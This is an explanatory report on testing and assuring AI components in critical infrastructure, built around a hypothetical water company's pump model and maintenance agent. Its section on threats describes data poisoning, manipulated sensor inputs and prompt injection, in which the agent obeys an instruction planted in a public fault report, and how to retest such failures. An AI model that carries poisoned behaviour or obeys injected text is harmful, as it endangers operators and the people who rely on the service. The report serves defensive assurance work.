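Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life. The Act sets no maximum failure rate. Under Article 9, the supplier must define metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" in advance and test the system against them. The Act therefore allows a high-risk system to make some errors, and the supplier proposes the acceptable rate.

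The supplier must state the accuracy level and the metric in the instructions for use, and describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect performance. Instructions that listed 99.9% accuracy for the pump model would be incomplete if the supplier knew that accuracy fell to 95% in a heatwave. The metric matters because counting all wrong settings gives a very different result from counting only the harmful ones.

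Article 15 requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that come from people or other systems. A supplier may achieve this robustness through backups or fail-safe plans. The start-stop rule could therefore be part of the evidence, provided it has its own level gauge.

The Article also covers feedback loops in systems that continue to learn. If the pump model keeps the reservoir low to save electricity, later training data will contain few examples of a full reservoir. The next version may then handle high levels badly, and each further retraining would reinforce the tendency to keep the reservoir low.

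The cybersecurity duty covers attempts to change a system's behaviour, such as tampering with training data or designing inputs that cause mistakes. The exclusion of cybersecurity components from the high-risk category does not weaken this duty. For example, a high-risk pump model has to resist attack even though a separate tool that only detects attacks is not itself high-risk.

For systems under Annex III, point 2, the supplier alone assesses compliance. An operator should therefore ask for the test report as well as the declaration of conformity. The report should state the number of independent test cases, the conditions they covered and the method for deciding which answers were wrong.

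### Monitoring, changes and incidents after sale

The Act divides the work after sale between the supplier (the "provider") and the organisation that uses the system (the "deployer"). A water company that buys its model is usually a deployer, but one that builds a model for its own use has both sets of duties.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. The deployer must monitor the system in use, tell the provider about risks and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Six months of logs for the pump model would contain about 52,500 recommendations. Keeping them longer would be sensible because the drift tests described earlier can need more than a year of results.

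A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. The Act defines such a modification as a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Planned changes are exempt, so the supplier could include monthly retraining in the first assessment, much as a manufacturer can with an FDA change plan. If the water company itself substantially modified a high-risk model, for example by adding a second reservoir, it would become the provider of the modified system.

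Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider normally has to report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, but the limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for such infrastructure disruption.

The word "irreversible" narrows that category considerably. In the earlier example, a frozen sensor left the town short of water for 80 minutes before staff restored the supply, which probably does not qualify unless it caused serious harm to someone's health. If the model burst a main and flooded homes, the property damage alone could qualify. The five days of bad settings before the reservoir emptied would not qualify, because they had not yet harmed anyone.

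The Act also bars a provider from altering the system during an investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause, unless it has first informed the authorities. This could conflict with a quick recovery, because reloading the approved model might erase the evidence. The water company can avoid the conflict by running on its fallback while the supplier copies the failed model, its settings and its logs.

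### New dates and unfinished standards

The infrastructure duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027, and moved the rules for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, as ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* reports. Other parts of the Act already apply, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

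The Commission's guidelines were also late. They were due on 2 February 2026, but the Commission did not publish the draft until 19 May. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* attributes the delay partly to member states' difficulty in appointing enforcers.

If a system is already in service when the high-risk duties begin, they apply to it only after a significant change in its design, though separate rules cover systems used by public authorities. A pump model installed in 2026 could therefore stay outside the duties for years, and its supplier might postpone a useful redesign to avoid them.

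Suppliers also need technical standards to turn "appropriate" accuracy into tests they can run. If a supplier follows a harmonised standard whose reference the Commission has published, authorities presume that its system complies with the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original 2025 deadline for these standards. The first draft to reach public enquiry, in October 2025, covered quality management, not accuracy or robustness.

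General AI standards may not suit infrastructure. CISA and its partners said in December 2025 that current international standards mostly fit AI in business IT, and that AI might not meet the strict safety standards of operational technology. Until suitable standards exist, suppliers have to justify their own thresholds, and two could reasonably choose different ones for the same task.

### The December 2025 guidance on AI in OT

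The guidance from CISA and its partners gives operators more practical detail than the Act, but it is voluntary. Operators following it first consider whether an established technology would meet the need. The water company would therefore compare the pump model with the start-stop rule on cost and safety before testing the model.

If the operator still wants AI, the agencies recommend testing it first in simple simulations, then on realistic equipment outside live operation, and in production only after sufficient results from both. This is much the same order as the fallback tests described earlier. Virtualised controllers, which are software copies of the real ones, can speed up testing when physical effects don't matter. The agencies let the operator decide what results are sufficient, and the operator can use the trial sizes worked out earlier.

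Their example of an AI project shows why measures of success need to be chosen carefully. A fictional organisation wants AI to detect generator failures 30 days ahead, cutting downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. Suppose the generator fails four times a year on average and each failure causes the same downtime. Even with no improvement, it would have a 43% chance of failing three times or fewer in a given year, so the project could appear to meet its downtime target by luck. The example also doesn't specify what share of failures the AI must catch for its detection to count as "reliable".

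The agencies also advise operators to compare false alarms with the base rate of real faults. Suppose a company has 100 pumps, each failing once every five years, and a model checks every pump once a week. There are 20 failures in 5,200 checks a year. If the model catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other checks, it raises about 122 alarms a year. Only about 15% of these are real, and the other 104 send staff to inspect healthy pumps.

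Safe operating bounds are the next layer. The operator defines a known good state and the limits of safe behaviour, so that staff know when to repair a system or restore it from a backup. A simple bound for the water company is a reserve of at least 1,000 cubic metres. The agencies expect mature operators to move from such fixed limits towards detecting more complicated faults. Fixed limits could not reveal the fault in the frozen level sensor, because its reading stayed within them throughout, even though it no longer matched the flow meters.

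Operators that set a limit for an AI system also need to specify what happens when the system crosses it. CISA and its partners tell operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for instance when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety requirements. Their guidance gives no figures, so operators would have to calculate their own.

Suppose the company automatically checks all twelve recommendations made each hour and withdraws the model if two or more are wrong. At the normal error rate of one in 1,000, with independent errors, it would withdraw the model about once every 21 months. In a heatwave, when one recommendation in 20 is wrong, the chance of withdrawal is about 12% an hour, so it would happen after around eight hours on average. If errors come in runs, the company would withdraw the model more often in ordinary weather, but it would do so during those runs,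 when the town most needs the fallback.

The operator also needs a practical way to stop using the AI. The agencies advise negotiating control over when AI features are switched on or off, and asking whether the product can work without a continuous connection to the vendor. They also want vendors to disclose signs that the AI can give improper advice, even if no attacker is involved. A vendor's ordinary notices about security flaws might leave out such signs.

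The agencies are firmer about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone and can invent plausible but false information. "Safety" here means physical safety, so this does not rule out using a language model to summarise maintenance records.

The agencies' advice is a sensible default for shutdowns and pressure limits, although a supplier could object that it is too broad. Language models have improved since December 2025, and one that correctly handled 300 independent, realistic demands would have test evidence for the weaker end of SIL 2. But that evidence would apply only to one version, one prompt and one mix of situations. The model would also need a backup against invented readings, and it adds little if that backup can make the safety decision.

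It is harder to tell whether a decision has been delegated when a language model only advises. If the model summarises six alarms but omits the one about pressure, the operator may make the wrong decision without delegating it. The company could reduce this risk by keeping the original alarms on the same screen and requiring the operator to check the pressure gauge before acting.

### What "deterministic behaviour" could mean

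The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans a profile that would adapt its voluntary AI risk framework to critical infrastructure. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) set out the plan in April. The profile would help operators choose risk controls and explain their requirements to developers and suppliers. It would also cover explainability, resistance to attack, rigorous testing, graceful degradation (losing performance gradually instead of all at once) and fail-safe operation.

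NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last updated on 30 September 2026, still listed the profile as a concept note. NIST is also revising the parent framework, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework*, so operators have no finished requirements to test against.

Sheh and Stanley list a "need for deterministic behavior" among the sector's stringent requirements but do not define it. Their examples apply the word to different parts of a system. One is a "deterministic" diagnostic assistant that gives traceable reasons for its recommendations, and another is a robot with a deterministic fail-safe controller, which could be separate from the AI. An operator who copied the requirement into a contract would not know which property the supplier had promised.

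| Property | In the water company | How to test it | Can a probabilistic component supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable output | The same readings always give the same pump settings | Run recorded inputs again on the same version | Often, if the operator controls the version, software and hardware |
| Predictable limits | No setting can take the pressure above the maximum | Prove or test the device that enforces the limit | Usually only with a separate limiter |
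| Correct output | Each setting keeps the town supplied and the plant safe | Judge independent cases from the operational profile | Only as a proportion of cases |

Repeatability helps engineers investigate a failure. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, NIST noted in a November 2026 workshop report that AI may give different outputs under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce. The pump model can probably repeat its answers, but a hosted language model often can't, even at temperature zero. An operator that runs a language model on its own hardware can make its answers more repeatable by not changing the software or how the computer groups requests, though this usually makes the model slower.

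But repeatability does little to show that a system is safe. A program that took its pump settings from a fixed list of random numbers would be perfectly repeatable, but it would run the pumps badly.

Exact repeats are also rare in live operation. If each of the pump model's four inputs could take 1,000 values, there would be a trillion combinations. At 105,120 recommendations a year, covering each combination once would take about 9.5 million years. The company needs to know how the model responds to readings close to those it has already processed, which a repeat test doesn't measure.

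Predictable limits are more useful. Control engineers often call a network deterministic when each message arrives within a known time, whatever the message contains. The water company can impose similar limits on the pump model from outside. If the controllers discard any setting older than ten minutes, and a separate switch stops the pumps at dangerous pressure, both limits hold even if the model's recommendations are random. This is the principle behind runtime assurance. Engineers can sometimes prove limits for a small neural network by calculating every output that a range of inputs could produce, but this becomes much harder as networks grow.

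Limits have drawbacks. If the company allowed only one change of pump setting every half-hour, it would reduce wear but might block the right response to a sudden rise in demand. The limiter can also be set incorrectly, for example if an engineer enters the maximum pressure in the wrong units.

Customers care most about correctness, which repeatability does not provide. A long enough trial can support a claim about how often the pump model causes harm, but not that its next setting will be right.

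A reasonable reading of NIST's phrase would therefore require predictable limits for the whole system, repeatability where engineers need to investigate incidents, and a measured error rate for the AI component. If the final profile required every AI component to be deterministic in all three senses, it would rule out nearly every machine learning use it is meant to guide. Sheh and Stanley probably don't intend that, because their examples include AI agents with tested guardrails and optimisation systems that degrade gracefully while alerting supervisors.

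### Functional safety standards

Functional safety engineers have long kept unpredictable technology out of safety functions. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI for fault correction at SIL 2 and above. It was written before modern machine learning and has little guidance for engineers with good reason to use a trained model.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, addresses that case. As a technical report, it contains information and suggestions, not requirements that a supplier can be certified against. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can handle the first class. They do not fully cover the second, but engineers can identify the properties it needs and methods for achieving them. No adequate set of methods exists for the third. A small, fixed network with few inputs might qualify for the second class, while a general-purpose language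 model would probably fall into the third.

The report also describes how the AI can relate to the safety function. The AI might carry out that function, support it with diagnostics, or serve only as a tool for developing it. It might also be outside the function but able to affect it indirectly, or have no effect because engineers have separated the two. The same model can therefore need very different evidence depending on its role.

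The pump model is outside the pressure protection, but it can change how often the switch has to act. Suppose the switch fails once in every 100 times it has to act. Under the old start-stop rule, pressure reached the danger point once every two years, so engineers would expect a burst about once in 200 years. If the pump model pushes pressure to that point four times a year, the expected interval falls to 25 years, even though the switch itself has not changed.

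The change could also affect how engineers assess the switch. IEC 61508 treats a safety function as low-demand only if it has to act at most once a year. At four demands a year, the standard's hourly failure bands would apply instead. The company should record each time the switch operates and treat an increase as a fault in the pump model, even if the switch works every time.

Sharma and Pursiainen describe TR 5469 as covering the use of non-AI safety functions to keep AI-controlled equipment safe. They pair it with ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 specification on controllability, which covers whether people can observe the system, take control of it and verify that the handover works, and how the system reacts to uncertainty. They conclude that AI in infrastructure should have more autonomy only where people can monitor it, interrupt it and take control in time. For the water company, "in time"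 means within the two-hour tolerance, and a 110-minute changeover leaves only ten minutes to spare.

ISO and IEC have been developing a successor to TR 5469, the TS 22440 series, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Assessors could then check a supplier's work against requirements, not only general suggestions. The requirements would be voluntary unless a regulator or contract imposed them, and they would not remove the limits on what can be inferred from a test record without failures.

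### Nuclear and electricity regulators

Sector regulators decide how much of this evidence an operator needs. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and its energy regulator, Ofgem, are near opposite ends of the range.

A nuclear site licence legally requires the operator to produce and maintain a safety case. ONR's assessment principles and technical guides are advice for its inspectors, but an operator that departs from them has to justify its alternative. For computer-based safety systems, ONR looks for evidence of "production excellence", meaning that the developers specified, built and checked the system to a high standard. It also looks for independent confidence-building, in which people outside the development team examine the finished system, including by statistical testing where appropriate.

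A machine-learning component could pass one part and fail the other. To support a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands at 99% confidence, it would need to handle about 4,600 realistic demands without a failure, and a test bench could supply them. But if the component is a neural network, its developers can't trace each safety requirement to the code that carries it out, as developers of conventional protection software can, because what the network has learned is spread across thousands or millions of numbers. Good records of the training data and tests would help, but they would not replace that traceability. A simple hardwired system beside the AI, like the secondary system at Sizewell B, could make the safety case easier.

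In May 2025, Ofgem published guidance on the ethical use of AI in the energy sector. It covers governance, risk management and staff skills, and asks companies to match their controls to the risk. It sets no general failure rate or minimum number of tests, and adds no duties to those already in energy law and companies' licences. An electricity network company therefore has more freedom to choose its evidence, but also more responsibility for explaining why it is enough.

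The two regulators oversee different systems, which partly justifies the difference in their approaches. A reactor protection system has a narrow task that engineers can specify exactly, and a failure could be catastrophic. Energy companies use AI for tasks as varied as answering customers and forecasting load, and a nuclear-style assessment of a customer chatbot would waste effort. The weakness of a flexible approach is that two network operators could test the same switching model to very different standards.

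If a model recommends which circuits to reconnect after a storm, one operator might accept 95% agreement with its engineers on past storms. Another might also require that the model make no dangerous recommendations across 3,000 varied simulated faults, and that a separate device block unsafe switching. Both could describe their testing as proportionate, but only the second would have strong evidence about dangerous errors. An electricity operator could sensibly use the nuclear approach for the few AI components that can energise or disconnect equipment, and lighter tests for those that only forecast demand.

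## How AI testing relates to cyber assurance

If an electricity company's switching model made no dangerous recommendations in 3,000 varied simulated faults, the company would have strong evidence that the model is safe during storms and equipment failures. The evidence would be much weaker for attacks, because intruders can look for a situation the simulation left out. Operators rely on cyber assurance to deal with intruders, and most had audits, scans and penetration tests long before they had AI. These methods support several claims about an AI component, but they do not measure how often its answers are right.

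### What each cyber assurance method supports

In a control audit, an assessor checks whether an organisation has the security controls it claims, such as restricted access, backups and records of changes. Some audits lead to a certificate. Under ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for managing information security, an outside body certifies an organisation for three years and checks it every year. The auditor examines how the organisation manages security, so two suppliers could both be certified even if one's pump model were right 99.9% of the time and the other's only 97%. A supplier that retrains its model every month would also release 36 versions before its certificate expired.

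Anyone testing the model still needs an audit of access and change control, which supports the claims that the model in service is the one that passed and that nobody tampered with the test data. Even three years of trials without a failure would prove little if any employee could replace the model afterwards without leaving a record.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) publishes the Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF), which regulators use to assess operators of essential services. According to UK Government Security's *Introduction to the CAF*, an organisation uses it to assess itself, and an independent assessor uses it in the assurance review. Under the latest edition, NCSC's *Cyber Assessment Framework V4.0* (2025), an organisation falls short if it assumes assurance "because there have been no known problems to date". An AI trial that runs for three years without a harmful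 recommendation can support a reliability claim if the trial resembled normal use, but three years without a known intrusion is very little evidence of security, because a capable attacker may not have tried yet or may have succeeded unnoticed.

Vulnerability management means tracking, ranking and fixing known software flaws. For the pump model, it covers the server's operating system and the software libraries that run the model. It doesn't cover the model getting one setting in 20 wrong during a heatwave, because that weakness comes from what the model learned and isn't listed in any public catalogue of flaws.

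A penetration test can show whether the testers could reach the model's server, steal the model or change a setting on its way to the pumps. If they fail, the company knows only that this team found no way in within the time and scope it had. The scope often excludes the model's own behaviour, so the company has to ask for that separately. Testing OT is also risky, because a scan that wouldn't affect an office computer can stop an old pump controller. The NCSC gave this risk as an example in the previous edition of the CAF but dropped it from the current one.

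Threat-led testing imitates particular attackers on a firm's live systems. The Bank of England runs a scheme called CBEST for UK financial firms. The European Central Bank's TIBER-EU is the equivalent framework in the EU, where DORA also requires selected firms to carry out such tests. Specialists first study who might attack the firm and what methods those attackers use. A "red team" then tries the same methods on the live systems, for at least twelve weeks under TIBER-EU. Only a small group inside the firm knows about the test, so the staff who defend the systems respond as they would to a real attack. Afterwards, attackers and defenders review the events together, and the firm plans its repairs.

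For the water company, a threat-led test could show whether a skilled attacker can reach the pump model and how long staff take to notice false settings. This makes it the closest cyber equivalent of freezing the level sensor without telling the control room. But the test is one campaign by one team, so if the red team never reaches the model, the company can't calculate from that result the probability that the next attacker will fail.

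Security staff also monitor system logs for signs of intrusion, such as a login at an unusual hour, and the same logs can help engineers watch for drift. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, recommends that operators analyse logs for unexpected behaviour caused by drift or data tampering. Drift and tampering can look identical, as with the frozen sensor, so security staff should check who had access to the meter data while engineers compare it with an independent gauge.

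### Average-case and worst-case failure

Reliability is an average over normal use. Let w(x) be the share of recommendations that the model makes in situation x. Let f(x) be 1 if its answer in that situation is harmful and 0 if it is not. The probability of a harmful recommendation is then

Σ w(x) f(x)

Engineers can reduce this sum by fixing the most frequent faults, and a very rare fault hardly affects it. Security depends instead on whether f(x) = 1 for any situation an attacker can bring about, however rarely that situation normally occurs.

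Suppose the pump model has a fault that appears once in ten million normal uses. At 105,120 recommendations a year, the company would see it about once in 95 years, far better than its target of one harmful recommendation a year. An attacker who knew about the fault and could feed the model false readings could trigger it at the next recommendation and again five minutes later. If ten water companies ran the same model, the attack could work at all ten.

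The attacker first has to find the fault, and its rarity gives little protection if the attacker has stolen a copy of the model. A program that tried 1,000 random inputs a second on the copy would find the fault in under three hours on average. If the attacker could query only the live model, once every five minutes, the same search would take 95 years. Keeping the model secret and limiting queries can therefore matter more than making the fault slightly rarer. ETSI requires developers who give outsiders access to a model to protect it against attacks made through that access, and gives limiting the query rate as an example.

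The risk also depends on how many inputs an attacker can control. Suppose each of the model's four inputs can take 1,000 values and the harmful combinations are spread evenly. An attacker who can falsify only the weather forecast has 1,000 choices at any moment, and the chance that at least one is harmful is about one in 10,000. If the attacker could test those choices on a copy of the model, the wait for an opportunity would be about five weeks, which is much longer than five minutes but much shorter than 95 years.

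Repairs also affect accidental failures and attacks differently. If a model has 200 equally common faults and engineers fix 198 of them, failures in normal use fall by 99%. But an attacker needs to find only one overlooked weakness, as the Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* notes. The repairs still help, because a random search for a fault would take 100 times as long, but the company can't claim that they cut the risk of attack by 99%.

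Backups need the same caution, because an attacker can deliberately make two otherwise independent systems fail together. The pressure switch protects the main from both a heatwave error and a setting chosen by an attacker, but only if someone who controls the model can't also reach the switch. The company should therefore keep the switch off the network that carries the model's settings.

### Threats aimed at the model

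Designers must understand a machine-learning system's particular vulnerabilities before they can assure users that it is safe and secure, according to NCSC's *Machine learning principles*. The most important vulnerabilities here are data poisoning, manipulated inputs and prompt injection.

Data poisoning means putting malicious data into a training set to damage or steer the model trained on it. An intruder who altered the company's stored flow records might teach the pump model to pump too little on certain mornings. Ordinary tests could easily miss this. If the altered behaviour appears in only one situation in 10,000, a suite of 1,000 randomly chosen situations has about a 10% chance of triggering it.

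ETSI warns that developers who train on public data will probably discover any poisoning only after training, if at all. It requires them to document where the data came from and how they obtained it, so that they can check their training sets when someone reports a poisoned source. An auditor can inspect this documentation even when no test of the model reveals a fault. The water company could similarly protect its private records by storing a copy that the people who retrain the model can't edit.

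Attackers can also manipulate the inputs the model receives in use, without changing the model itself. Random meter errors tend to cancel out over a day, but an attacker can push every reading in the same direction. If an attacker kept the flow readings 2% low and also hid the falling reservoir level, the pumps could fall short by 240 cubic metres a day. The reserve would run out in under two weeks, even though every flow reading stayed within the meter's usual error.

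Defences against manipulated inputs can make a system less reliable. A filter that rejects any flow above the highest on record would block some false readings, but it would also reject true ones during a record heatwave. The company has to test the filter on genuine extreme readings as well as false ones.

Prompt injection affects language models and the agents built on them. An attacker places instructions in text that the model should treat only as information, such as a document or an email. Ordinary software keeps commands separate from data, but a language model receives both as text and can confuse them. The water company's maintenance agent might read a fault report from a member of the public and follow an instruction in it as if a manager had written it.

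Training can make a model less likely to obey such instructions, but ETSI warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after operators apply controls. Limits on what the agent can do are therefore essential. ETSI requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that its function requires. The block on taking two pumps out of service at once would hold whatever the agent had read.

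Some attacks do not reduce a model's accuracy. In model inversion, for example, an attacker studies a model's answers to infer private information from its training data. A model could pass every reliability test and still leak data this way.

### From finding a fault to retesting the repair

Security testers and reliability testers also treat a fault differently once they have found it.

| Step | Typical software flaw | Error in a trained model |
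|---|---|---|
| Finding | Search for one flaw that an attacker could use | Sample realistic cases and count the errors |
| Reproducing | Repeat the same steps on the same version | Repeat the input, many times for a language model |
| Judging severity | Access an attacker would need, and the damage they could do | Harm from each error, and how often it occurs |
| Repairing | Correct the faulty code | Retrain, change the inputs or add outside limits |
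| Retesting | Repeat the attack and check that other functions still work | Run fresh cases from the whole operational profile |

Under the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF), an organisation that uses automated decision-making should understand well how the technology works and be able to replicate its decisions. The pump model probably meets this standard, but a hosted language model often doesn't. Saved inputs and outputs would let an investigator see what the maintenance agent did, but not reproduce its decisions.

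An engineer and a security assessor can rank the same faults in opposite orders. Suppose one fault in the pump model wastes £5 of electricity 1,000 times a year, which costs £5,000 annually. The fault that appears once in 95 years would cut off the town and cost £400,000, or about £4,200 a year on average. An engineer who ranked faults by average annual cost would fix the wasted electricity first. A security assessor would start with the rare fault if an attacker could trigger it.

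Trained models differ most from ordinary software in how they are repaired. A programmer can often find the lines of code that cause a flaw, change them and explain why the flaw has gone, whereas retraining changes the whole model. Suppose engineers add more heatwave data, and the error rate in heatwaves falls from 50 to 10 in 1,000. A retest on heatwaves alone would show 80% fewer errors. But if the rate during the rest of the year rises from 1 to 4 in 1,000, and heatwaves fill 2% of the year, the total number of errors roughly doubles.

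Software patches can also be faulty. NCSC lists updates that "often introduce new problems or fail to address existing issues" among the signs of an unsatisfactory software supplier. But a single successful retest is much stronger evidence when the repair removes a specific flaw than when it only makes an error less likely.

Suppose testers find that the maintenance agent follows a planted instruction in 20% of attempts. The supplier retrains it, the testers try 30 more times, and every attempt fails. By the rule of three, this rules out only success rates above about 10%. An agent that still followed the instruction 5% of the time would have a 21% chance of passing the retest, yet an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. Testers should therefore report the number of attempts and the highest success rate they could not rule out, rather than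 describe the agent as fixed.

### Standards and frameworks for AI security

Four sources help operators bring AI into their cyber assurance.

| Source | Edition | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | V2.1.1, December 2025 | Security requirements for AI from design to disposal |
| UK Cyber Assessment Framework | V4.0, August 2025 | Restrictions on automated decisions and closer checks on software suppliers |
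| MITRE ATLAS | Monthly releases | A catalogue of attacks on AI, with defences and case studies |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | A way to fit AI into NIST's Cybersecurity Framework |

ETSI EN 304 223 began as a technical specification in April 2025 and became a European Standard in December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standard. It sets out 13 principles for developers, operators and the people who control the data. It requires developers and operators to re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use, so the water company could not rely on its supplier's results alone.

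The ETSI standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and a supplier can claim to meet it without following the recommendations. Developers have to test a model's security before they release it, and operators have to test the system before they deploy it. ETSI only recommends using independent security testers and checking the logs for drift. It also recommends, but does not require, that developers treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. A buyer should ask the supplier which recommendations it followed. The standard sets no pass mark for accuracy, so a model that forecasts demand badly could still meet it in full.

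Under a new indicator in the current CAF, organisations that use automated decision-making should restrict it to prevent actions that could harm the network and information systems behind an essential service. This supports the case for outside limits on the pump model, although the wording doesn't fit the example exactly, because a burst main is damage to a pipe, not to an information system. The new edition also calls for a risk assessment when an organisation introduces new or emergent technology, and treats software updates that receive little or no testing as a sign of failure.

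In *Introducing the Cyber Assessment Framework 4.0*, Waller (2025) interprets the changes to mean that operators should be able to see how AI behaves, how it makes decisions and how someone could influence it. He adds that the CAF is not a compliance checklist for AI. Waller works for NCC Group, a consultancy that sells help with the framework, but his interpretation matches the new indicators. He also notes that each regulator sets its own date for moving to the new edition. Local government in England, for example, planned to start in September 2026, according to Local Digital's *Answers to your questions about the CAF for local government*. Two operators assessed under the CAF in the same month may therefore have used different editions.

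MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a fast-growing public catalogue of the ways attackers target AI systems. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 33 case studies for data version 5.0.0, from autumn 2025. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide from the security vendor Vectra AI, gives 84 techniques and 42 case studies for version 5.1.0, from November, and mentions a version 5.4.0 in February 2026. Some of this growth probably reflects better cataloguing, so it doesn't measure how fast attacks are increasing. But a red team that works from last year's list will miss techniques that are now public.

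*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes ATLAS's move to monthly releases and a new filter that separates emerging threats from mature ones. ATLAS rates the maturity of each technique by the evidence behind it. A "feasible" technique, for example, has worked in a research or academic setting. An operator with little time could start with the techniques that have stronger evidence.

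Cunningham and Dotter also report work on code that imitates attacks on AI, starting with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. The code is planned for public release. The water company could run the same attacks on every new version of its agent, much as it runs the regression suite on every new pump model. Passing would show that the agent resists known attacks. However, the catalogue gives no frequencies from which to calculate a failure rate, and the next attacker may use a technique that isn't in it.

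NIST's Cyber AI Profile is separate from the critical-infrastructure profile that NIST is also planning. The preliminary draft (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), which was open for comment until 30 January 2026, covers three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. An operator can sort its risks into these areas. False training data for the pump model belongs under securing AI, a model that ranks security alerts belongs under defence, and criminals who use AI to find flaws in the billing system belong under resisting attacks. Only the first of these risks concerns the pump model's own behaviour, so a company could have an active "AI security" programme that never tested the pump model.

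NIST intended to release a fuller public draft during 2026. It held working sessions in April and May, but the project's renamed web page, *Cyber SI Profile*, lists only the preliminary draft, with the status "Reviewing Comments". Operators can use the draft to organise their work but should not write it into a contract as a settled standard.

### Fast security updates and slow revalidation

Security teams want to install updates quickly, while model testers need time to check each change. In July 2026, the Bank of England warned that financial firms would have to patch software substantially more often under all three of its scenarios for AI's effect on cyber risk. Even in the best scenario, the fixes themselves could cause outages. The Bank advised firms to plan for a lasting change rather than a temporary surge.

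The evidence is strongest where companies have counted repairs. Mozilla reported fixing 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal rate. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, covered 26 publicly recorded vulnerabilities in its May 2026 update, compared with fewer than five in a usual month. A larger figure from Anthropic is harder to interpret. By 22 May, its Claude Mythos Preview model had identified 23,019 candidate flaws in open-source software, but Anthropic had disclosed only 1,596 (7%) to the software's maintainers, and some of the rest may be false alarms.

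The Bank was writing about software patches. An AI component makes the problem harder because a patch to the libraries or hardware drivers that run a model can alter the model's outputs, for example by changing how numbers are rounded.

The water company's full test sequence for a new version takes at least six weeks, with four of parallel running and two of limited live use, so it can complete about eight a year. If security patches arrive every two weeks, there will be 26 a year. The company could test three patches together, but it would then change three things at once, and the oldest flaw in each batch would stay open for about ten weeks.

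Under NCSC's framework, operators should mitigate announced vulnerabilities promptly, but they should not accept updates that have had little or no testing. Patching is only one way to mitigate a vulnerability, so the company could disconnect the server from outside networks or block the affected function while it tests the patch.

A rough calculation can help the company decide whether to delay a patch for testing. Suppose an untested patch has a 2% chance of causing a serious failure, and an attack would do equal harm. If attackers have a 1% chance of exploiting the flaw on any given day, a six-week delay carries a 34% risk of attack, so the company should patch at once. If the server is well isolated and the daily chance is only one in 5,000, the delay carries a risk of about 0.8%, and testing first is safer. The two risks are equal at a daily chance of about one in 2,100. Nobody can estimate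 these probabilities precisely, but the company may be able to tell whether its daily chance is above or below that level.

Alternatively, the company can install the patch immediately, fall back on the start-stop rule to run the pumps, and return to the model after testing. If the model saves £200 of electricity a day, six weeks without it costs £8,400, which may be reasonable for closing a dangerous flaw. Running the pumps on the rule would also serve as a contingency plan for flaws that have no patch, which ETSI requires developers to prepare for. This doesn't work if the flaw is in the pump controllers, because the rule runs on them too. The company also can't switch to the rule for every patch, because with a new one every fortnight and six weeks of testing for each, the model would never return to service.

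Most patches therefore need a faster test. If a patch should leave the pump model's settings unchanged, the company can run a year of recorded readings through the patched and unpatched systems and compare the settings. At a tenth of a second each, 105,120 readings take under three hours. The old settings serve as the reference, so no engineer has to judge each answer. If every setting matched and the readings were independent, the rule of three would put the upper limit at about three changed settings a year. Neighbouring readings are too similar for that figure to be exact, but the test is still far more informative than checking that the server starts.

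A replay can't show that the patch closed the security flaw, so a security tester must also repeat the attack. The company should also measure response times, because a patched system could produce identical settings too late to use. If any settings differ, engineers review those cases before the model returns to service. A retrained model will produce many differences by design, and it needs the full six weeks unless an advance change plan covers it.

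Hosted language models are the hardest to update safely. The provider may change the model without notice, and because replaying the same inputs won't give identical answers, the company has to compare error rates over hundreds of checks. Until it has those results, it can limit the maintenance agent to drafting work orders for a person to approve. ETSI recommends that developers provide versioned interfaces and give operators preview access to new versions, which would let the company begin its checks before the change reaches the live service.

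## Building one test programme and one assurance case

The water company's safety engineers, continuity planners and security staff already run their own tests. A separate programme for AI would repeat some of this work and could leave gaps between the teams. If the company freezes the level sensor's reading without telling the control room, a single exercise can test how quickly staff notice a silent error, whether they restore pumping within two hours and whether anyone checks for tampering.

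### From an inventory to a test plan

The company begins with its inventory of AI components and links each one to a service. Suppose it finds four: the pump model, the maintenance agent, a language model that sorts customers' emails, and a security model that cuts suspicious devices off from the network. A list of operational AI could easily omit the security model, because the security team bought it to protect computers. But the model can disconnect a pump controller, so the company links it to the water supply.

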